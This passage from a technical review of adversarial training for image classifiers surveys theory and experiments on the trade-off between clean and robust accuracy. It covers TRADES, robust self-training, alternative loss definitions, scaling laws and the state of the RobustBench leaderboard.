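The separation argument fails if some photographs are ambiguous, because even the best possible classifier then makes mistakes. Morris and colleagues cover this case in their October 2026 paper. They compare two classifiers for a two-class problem. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error on clean inputs, and the robust classifier has the lowest possible error under attack. Their theorem limits how far apart the two decision boundaries can be:

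- at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth
- at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners

Halving the budget therefore halves the limit for a smooth boundary and reduces it by about 30% for one with corners. An earlier bound by two of the same mathematicians scales as ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. An image has so many inputs that halving ε barely lowers this bound.

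The theorem concerns the position of the boundary, but the accuracy lost depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries. The theorem also requires that the densities of the two classes change smoothly near the boundary and cross there at a clear angle. The constant in the bound can also be large. For a smooth boundary, it grows in proportion to d, and d times ε is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255. Since no two images are more than 1 apart in L∞ distance, the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

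The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a limit on linear classifiers. The two results are still compatible, because Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the perturbation budget shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues tie the budget to the features that the perturbation has to reverse.

### Why existence is not enough

The nearest-class classifier needs the distance to every possible cat picture. With a finite training set, it can use only the distances to the cat pictures in that set, and a new cat picture may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat.

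Separation is also a weak condition, because two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ a lot at some pixel. If someone randomly labelled a set of photographs without near-duplicates, images with different labels would still be far apart. The nearest-class rule would classify all of them perfectly and robustly, but it would be useless on new photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern particular datasets and don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole distribution.

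The finite-data version of Morris and colleagues' theorem requires roughly ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, even C = 1.5 gives a number with more than 6,900 digits, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for images. The figure doesn't estimate how much data training requires, because real images have far more structure than this worst case allows for.

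Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that robust training falls short in generalisation. On CIFAR-10, their TRADES network with β = 6 classified 98.9% of training images correctly when clean and 91.2% under PGD-10. On test images, the figures were 84.5% and 48.6%. An ordinary network scored 100% on clean training images and 93.8% on clean test images. Robust training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about one point on images the network had seen and by more than nine on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies a different kind of network, whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. It also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

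Network size also affects the trade-off. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TRADES with β = 6 reduced a small network's clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. A larger network's clean accuracy rose from 99.51% to 99.59%, and its accuracy under PGD-10 was 98.73%. This fits Nakkiran's argument, cited by Morris and colleagues, that the trade-off can arise because a model is too simple to be both accurate and robust.

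Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.37% to 62.41%. Improving both with such a simple change suggests that the trade-off was not yet at its limit. On CIFAR-10, dropout added 3.7 points of robust accuracy to TRADES with β = 6 but only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

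Making the network smoother did not always improve accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halved the measured rate at which the output changed with the input, but clean accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92% and robust accuracy stayed at about 82%.

### Correct examples that make a model worse

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when every label is correct and a perfect model exists, so misleading labels on some perturbed images need not be the cause.

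Their example is a linear model with three inputs and true weights (2, 0, 1), so the second input has no effect. Training starts with one example, (0, 0, 1), whose correct value is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the method picks the one with the smallest squared length, (0, 0, 1). A second example, (1, 1, 0), has a correct value of 2, and the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 1). These give the first two inputs equal weight, although the second has no effect.

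Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the new example raises the average squared error from 1 × 2² + 10 × 0² = 4 to 1 × 1² + 10 × 1² = 11, even though the example is correct. A third example that varies only the first input, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero.

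On this account, accuracy drops because the model has too few examples to correct its built-in preferences, and the drop should shrink with more data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training did narrow with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reducing it when they were plentiful. The two results may reflect different stages of the same trend. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

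Raghunathan and colleagues study robust self-training as a remedy. In this approach, which did best in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network labels the extra images before robust training begins. Those labels keep the robust network's predictions close to the ordinary network's. In the linear setting, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never gives a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

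The table shows their results for a large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, under a 20-step gradient attack. The last four rows use the same 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| VAT-like consistency training | 83.2 | 56.5 |
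| Robust self-training, plain adversarial | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training greatly improved accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. The labels from the ordinary network matter as well as the extra images, because the VAT-like method used the same images without those labels and was less accurate on clean images than TRADES, which used neither. Robust training still reduces clean accuracy somewhat. The fairest comparison is with ordinary self-training, which was 4.6 points more accurate on clean images than the best robust network.

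For small perturbations, robust self-training was more accurate on clean images than ordinary training at every sample size. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% without extra images, and raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robustness to some changes evidently doesn't reduce clean accuracy, perhaps because a camera could have taken the altered picture.

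### A different definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off comes from the quantity that training minimises. Suppose the true probability that a slightly blurred picture shows a cat is 0.90, and that it is 0.70 for a perturbed version that is harder to make out. A perfect network would output these numbers. The usual robust error compares the network's output on the perturbed picture with the true probability for the original, which gives a KL divergence of 0.116. It therefore penalises a perfect network and favours one whose output changes too little between the two pictures.

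Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the output at each point with the truth at the same point:

average over x of [ max over x' of KL( p_true(x') ‖ p(x') ) ]

A perfect network has a SCORE of zero. But nobody knows the true probabilities, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. If a proper distance replaces the KL divergence, however, the two errors are related by

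|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where R is the usual robust error and C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. At first, reducing R also reduces the upper limit on SCORE. Once R falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, and the network becomes too smooth. In a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when R reached roughly that value.

How much this explains depends on C, which is unknown for photographs. If a picture of a cat almost certainly still shows a cat after any perturbation within 8/255, C is close to zero and the two definitions are nearly the same. The redefinition also doesn't change robust accuracy, since Pang and colleagues assume that the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. They concede that a trade-off can remain when training data are limited.

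In practice, their method replaces the KL divergence with the squared error between probabilities. The theory only loosely supports this choice, since the plain distances it covers most directly mostly performed poorly. With the sum of absolute differences, a ResNet-18 reached at best 70.0% clean accuracy, against 83.4% with squared error. Squared error improved the clean accuracy of TRADES by two points with no loss of robustness.

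Pang and colleagues also trained a larger network on a million generated images, using squared error. Lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 60.78% to 60.89%. Zhang and colleagues' original sweep of β had shown a trade-off between the two accuracies, but none appeared in this range.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

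The table shows how several remedies changed the results of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each row compares networks from the same paper.

| Remedy | Starting method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | TRADES | 81.47 → 83.50 | 49.14 → 49.44 |
| Asymmetric TRADES | TRADES | 81.25 → 85.62 | 48.54 → 48.58 |
| AR-AT | TRADES | 81.25 → 87.82 | 48.54 → 49.02 |
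| RPAT | Plain adversarial training | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 |
| RPAT | TRADES | 79.67 → 80.02 | 47.62 → 47.47 |
| RPAT | MART | 77.93 → 75.44 | 46.70 → 47.03 |

The three papers' TRADES baselines differ by almost two points in clean accuracy and 1.5 under AutoAttack, so small gains deserve little weight.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, blame the consistency term for the trade-off, because its symmetric form also pulls the clean output towards the corrupted one. They found that the gradients of the label loss and the consistency term opposed each other for more than 40% of the network's parameters. Their method, AR-AT, holds the clean side fixed, as VAT does, and compares internal features instead of class probabilities. It also gives clean images their own batch normalisation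 during training.

Removing the gradient conflict by holding the clean side fixed helped only when combined with separate normalisation for clean and perturbed inputs. A simple symmetric version had 82.93% clean accuracy and 46.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Holding the clean side fixed lowered these to 82.47% and 45.21%, separate normalisation alone raised them to 84.35% and 47.96%, and the two together raised them to 85.51% and 49.30%. Waseda and colleagues think that a fixed clean side lets clean and perturbed features drift apart, which shared normalisation handles badly.

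An AR-AT network scored 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% under PGD-20. Switching it at test time to the normalisation meant for clean images, with all other weights unchanged, raised its clean accuracy to 92.84% but reduced its accuracy under PGD-20 to 1.98%. The robust network evidently already had most of what an accurate classifier needs.

The asymmetric version of TRADES, which fixes the target, gained 4.4 points of clean accuracy. The fixed target may not explain all of the gain, because this version also adds a label loss on perturbed images, reverses the KL divergence and separates the normalisation. With shared normalisation, it scored only 80.90% on clean images, though its 49.93% under AutoAttack was the best of the variants.

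On the larger WRN-34-10, AR-AT raised clean accuracy from TRADES's 84.33% to 90.89% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.75% to 50.77%. With weights averaged during training, AR-AT reached 90.06% clean accuracy and 54.03% under AutoAttack. The TRADES baseline did not use this averaging, so part of the robust gain may come from the averaging rather than the asymmetry.

*Generalist++*, from October 2025, also attributes the trade-off to a conflict between tasks, but locates that conflict in the shared weights. Wang, Mo and colleagues train separate networks and then combine them, so no single network has to learn from competing losses at every update.

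Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to excessive consistency on difficult images. They measured how far an attack moved the logits of an adversarially trained network, and found that the logits moved less on images where the attack succeeded than where it failed. They conclude that training has already made the network too insensitive on difficult images, and that the remaining problem is a badly placed decision boundary.

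This measurement has a simpler reading. Misclassifying an image takes a smaller change in its logits when the image is close to the boundary than when it is confidently classified. Successful attacks could therefore show smaller logit changes even if training had not overdone anything.

Wang and Liu's method, RPAT, trains the network so that its logits change at a steady rate along the path from the clean image to the perturbed one. If the cat logit is 3 at the start and 1 at the end, it should be 2 halfway. Adding RPAT to existing methods gave small gains on CIFAR-10, but it lowered MART's clean accuracy by 2.5 points. With ReBAT, a stronger recent method, on WRN-34-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.78% to 54.97%.

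*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, also concerns images near the boundary, but attributes the loss of accuracy to the size of their training perturbations, which Wang, Ye and colleagues could shrink with little harm. Leaving some images unperturbed did a lot of harm in the experiments behind MART, but the network already misclassified those images, whereas *Robust Alignment* concerns images that it only just classifies correctly.

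## How much the objective matters beside data, model size and pre-training

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 TRADES network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The network that leads RobustBench scores 73.71% after training with nearly the same loss. Most of the 20-point gain therefore came from more training images, larger networks and better training schedules. The loss could still matter, because another loss might have produced a smaller gain with the same improvements. Comparisons that change only the loss test this more directly.

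### Plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART under equal conditions

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, TRADES (β = 6) and MART. Every run used ten attack steps at 8/255 and 200 epochs, without data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the training images). They also combined TRADES and MART with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which briefly moves the network's weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update.

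| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 66.03 | 17.80 | – |
| TRADES | 67.07 | 18.90 | 27.30 |
| MART | 64.07 | 18.40 | 25.70 |

TRADES scored highest under AutoAttack, but only 1.1 points separate the three losses. That gap means little, because the two TRADES networks trained without augmentation, apparently with the same settings, differ by 3.1 points. AWP added seven or eight points, and augmentation mattered even more. In a separate set of runs, TRADES scored 22.0% without augmentation and 34.4% with flips and shifts.

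All these networks score far below the roughly 48% that a ResNet-18 usually reaches with TRADES, so the ranking may not hold with better training. Results of this kind can easily reverse. Kozyra and Reinert's own penalty, which is based on a model of the image distribution and controls where the classifier should be smooth, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4 points when added to TRADES without augmentation, but lowered it by 8.7 points with flips and shifts.

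The loss made a larger difference in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which fine-tunes each of 40 pre-trained networks with plain adversarial training and with TRADES (β = 1). It uses six small datasets, such as flowers, cars and satellite images, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. Both losses use the same attack, so the comparison isolates the training loss. The attack takes ten steps at 4/255 and maximises the ordinary label loss, whereas the original TRADES attack maximises the KL divergence.

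Each fine-tuned network was then tested five ways on each dataset: on clean images, against AutoAttack in three norms, and on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. The table gives the average accuracy over all 30 tests after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, calculated from the published totals. ImageNet-1k is the standard ImageNet, and ImageNet-22k is a much larger version.

| Network and pre-training data | Plain adversarial training (%) | TRADES (%) |
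|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, ImageNet-22k | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ImageNet-1k | 48.0 | 54.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ImageNet-1k with adversarial training | 45.9 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, ImageNet-22k | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 26.3 | 29.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0, ImageNet-1k | 13.2 | 11.6 |

Switching to TRADES gained 12.7 points for the best network, ConvNeXt-base pre-trained on ImageNet-22k. With TRADES, the larger pre-training dataset gained about as much (11.3 points). The choice of network mattered far more, with TRADES results ranging from 11.6% to 66.0%.

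The full ranking counts how often each combination beats the others. TRADES placed higher than the other loss for 31 of the 40 pre-trained networks and took the first ten places. Its advantage was clearest for large networks and for those built wholly or partly from convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the image. The two losses had similar average rankings for networks built only from attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other.

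The advantage depended on the length of training. After five epochs, each loss accounted for five of the top ten places, and the combination that would rank first after 50 epochs averaged only 19% accuracy. Networks pre-trained with adversarial training took the top three places after five epochs, but none ranked above ninth after 50.

These averages don't show how much of TRADES's gain comes from robustness. Unlike plain adversarial training, TRADES applies its label loss to clean images, so some of the gain may come from clean accuracy. Tuning may also have affected the results. Each combination had the same 140 minutes for choosing learning rates and similar settings, and the results for plain adversarial training vary oddly between similar networks. ConvNeXt-tiny averaged 47.3% after pre-training on ImageNet-1k but only 29.9% after ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k, which looks more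 like a bad choice of settings than an effect of the loss.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends changing the loss between robust pre-training and fine-tuning, because five of the six best results with robustly pre-trained networks came from such a change. But all five networks had been pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of changing the loss from the benefit of TRADES.

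### Overfitting and early stopping

In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that long adversarial training often makes a network less robust. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best under attack on held-out images. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods, including TRADES.

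In the MART paper's results, the choice of when to stop training mattered almost as much as the choice between TRADES and plain adversarial training. TRADES's lead would shrink from 3.7 points to half a point if its final network were compared with the best network from plain adversarial training.

Early stopping by PGD accuracy can also favour checkpoints with gradient masking, as in the unstable TRADES runs. More training data addresses the cause of overfitting more directly by giving the network less opportunity to memorise individual images.

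### Starting with standard training

The schedule can also begin with ordinary training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, replaced the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones. This saved 17% of the training time, because an ordinary epoch took about 19 seconds on their hardware and an adversarial one about 124. They argue that the network first learns useful features such as edges and textures, and adversarial training then only has to make them robust.

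| Loss on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 70.16 → 72.97 | 36.23 → 36.21 |
| TRADES | 72.07 → 77.85 | 19.61 → 21.91 |
| MART | 68.92 → 69.22 | 32.27 → 33.74 |

Clean accuracy rose with all three losses, but the evidence for better robustness is weak. Accuracy under AutoAttack didn't change for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and it fell slightly on CIFAR-100 and by two points on MNIST. Replacing half of the adversarial epochs lowered robust accuracy by more than three points.

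The TRADES baseline of 19.61% is less than half of what other groups report, so these figures can't be used to rank the losses. The baseline may be low because Wang and colleagues took standard networks from a software library and changed only the last layer, although the first layers were designed for much larger images. The experiment supports using a short phase of ordinary training to save time, but it doesn't show that the phase would help a well-tuned TRADES network.

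### Unlabelled and generated images

TRADES suits images with missing or unreliable labels because only the first term of its loss uses the label. Suppose an automatic labeller calls a cat picture a dog, and the network gives the clean picture a cat probability of 0.90 and the perturbed one 0.45. Plain adversarial training would push the perturbed output further towards "dog", as the attacker wants. The label loss in TRADES also pushes the clean output towards "dog", but the KL divergence between the two outputs (0.45), multiplied by β = 6, pulls the perturbed output back towards "cat".

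In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss for robust self-training. With 500,000 extra images, their network scores 59.53% under AutoAttack, about 6.5 points more than the original TRADES network.

The KL term is convenient for such data, but the data also helps plain adversarial training. In Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison, adding the same extra images to both methods cut TRADES's lead from 9.6 points to 4.6, although part of that drop may be due to a weak starting figure for plain adversarial training.

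The next large gain came from generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, to produce up to 50 million images resembling the training set. They trained with TRADES at β = 5. Under AutoAttack, their largest network reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is still first on RobustBench.

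In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the data and the weight of the KL term separately. They trained a vision transformer, a network built from attention layers, using the same 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images. With only real images, it scored 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under PGD with 40 steps. When nine in ten training images were generated, it scored 94.40% and 73.77%.

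Changing β had a much smaller effect. As β rose from 2 to 6, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. With this much data, β mainly affects clean accuracy. (The 17-point gain from generated images probably includes some relief from robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues tested the last version of each network without early stopping.)

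This experiment varies only the weight of one loss, so it doesn't show that any other loss would do as well. But Cui and colleagues' improved KL loss fits the same pattern, since its advantage over the ordinary KL divergence was much smaller with generated images.

### Scaling laws

If data and size account for most of the progress, the next step is to ask how far they can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Nearly all runs used each image only once. The loss was always TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

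L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula gives the best way to divide compute between network size N and dataset size D. One training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. With good generated images, the best N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best D as compute to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more compute, the network should therefore be about nine times larger and the dataset about eleven times larger. With the worst generated images, the powers were about 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra compute should go into the network.

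By this measure, Wang, Pang and colleagues' network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network less than a third of the size on more data, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the larger network. Their largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

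The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. That is hundreds of millions of times more compute than the largest run used, so the prediction is a very long extrapolation.

The limit also applies only to WideResNets trained with TRADES. Every run in the fit used that combination, so the formula can't show how a better loss or network design would change the curve. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that network design matters. Their smaller transformer had about a third as many weights as Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet and scored 0.6 points higher under AutoAttack. A larger transformer, trained for five times as many epochs, reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack.

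### Images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these attacked images, and the three team members then classified the clean originals.

The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images and did much better on the originals. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the limit predicted by the formula. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

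They judged 727 of the attacked images, including some of horses, invalid because too few of the four classifiers could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had apparently turned the picture into a recognisable object of another class. Yang and colleagues' distances between classes had suggested that 8/255 was too small a change for this, but those distances only show that an attack can't turn one picture in the dataset into another. A blurry 32 × 32 picture may need a much smaller change to look like something else.

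The study is too small to establish the limit. Its participants were three researchers from one team, who are not a representative sample, and they saw the attacked versions first, which may have helped them with the originals. The attacks also targeted the network, so people might do worse on images designed to fool humans. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the participants' to 96.46%, but the participants' accuracy rises partly because their own answers determined which images to remove.

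Still, the finding means that some of the remaining 26% error, perhaps about seven percentage points, comes from the test rather than the network, and no training loss could fairly remove it.

### RobustBench in late 2026

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models for attacks at 8/255 and found none from after 2024. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is higher than the leading entry's 73.71%, so the leaderboard no longer shows the best published result.

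Bunzel names a different network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench ranks it second, because an attack that replaces this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the original network's 42.67%, so the apparent gains were gradient masking.

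Clean accuracy has improved along with robustness. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models, but they are still 5.85 points behind the best ordinary classifier. The same gap is 21 points on CIFAR-100, so more data and larger models have reduced the loss of clean accuracy much less where there are more classes and fewer real images of each.

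### Which of the four terms are still in use

TRADES is the only one of the four that still serves as a main loss for robust image classifiers. Wang, Pang and colleagues; Bartoldson and colleagues; and Wu and colleagues all used it to train their record-setting networks. It is also a standard baseline for new methods. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that plain adversarial training remains more common for very large networks, and notes that TRADES needs more memory because it stores the network's computations for both the clean and adversarial versions of each image.

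VAT is now used mainly as a baseline and a source of ideas, including for language models. Kozyra and Reinert compared their method with one derived from VAT that treats changes along the natural variation of the data separately from changes that depart from it. TRADES also uses VAT's KL term, with a stronger attack.

ALP and ATDA have largely dropped out of use. Neither appears in the 2025 and 2026 loss comparisons described here, and neither is the main loss of any record network. Their ideas are now used mainly in later pairing and alignment methods.
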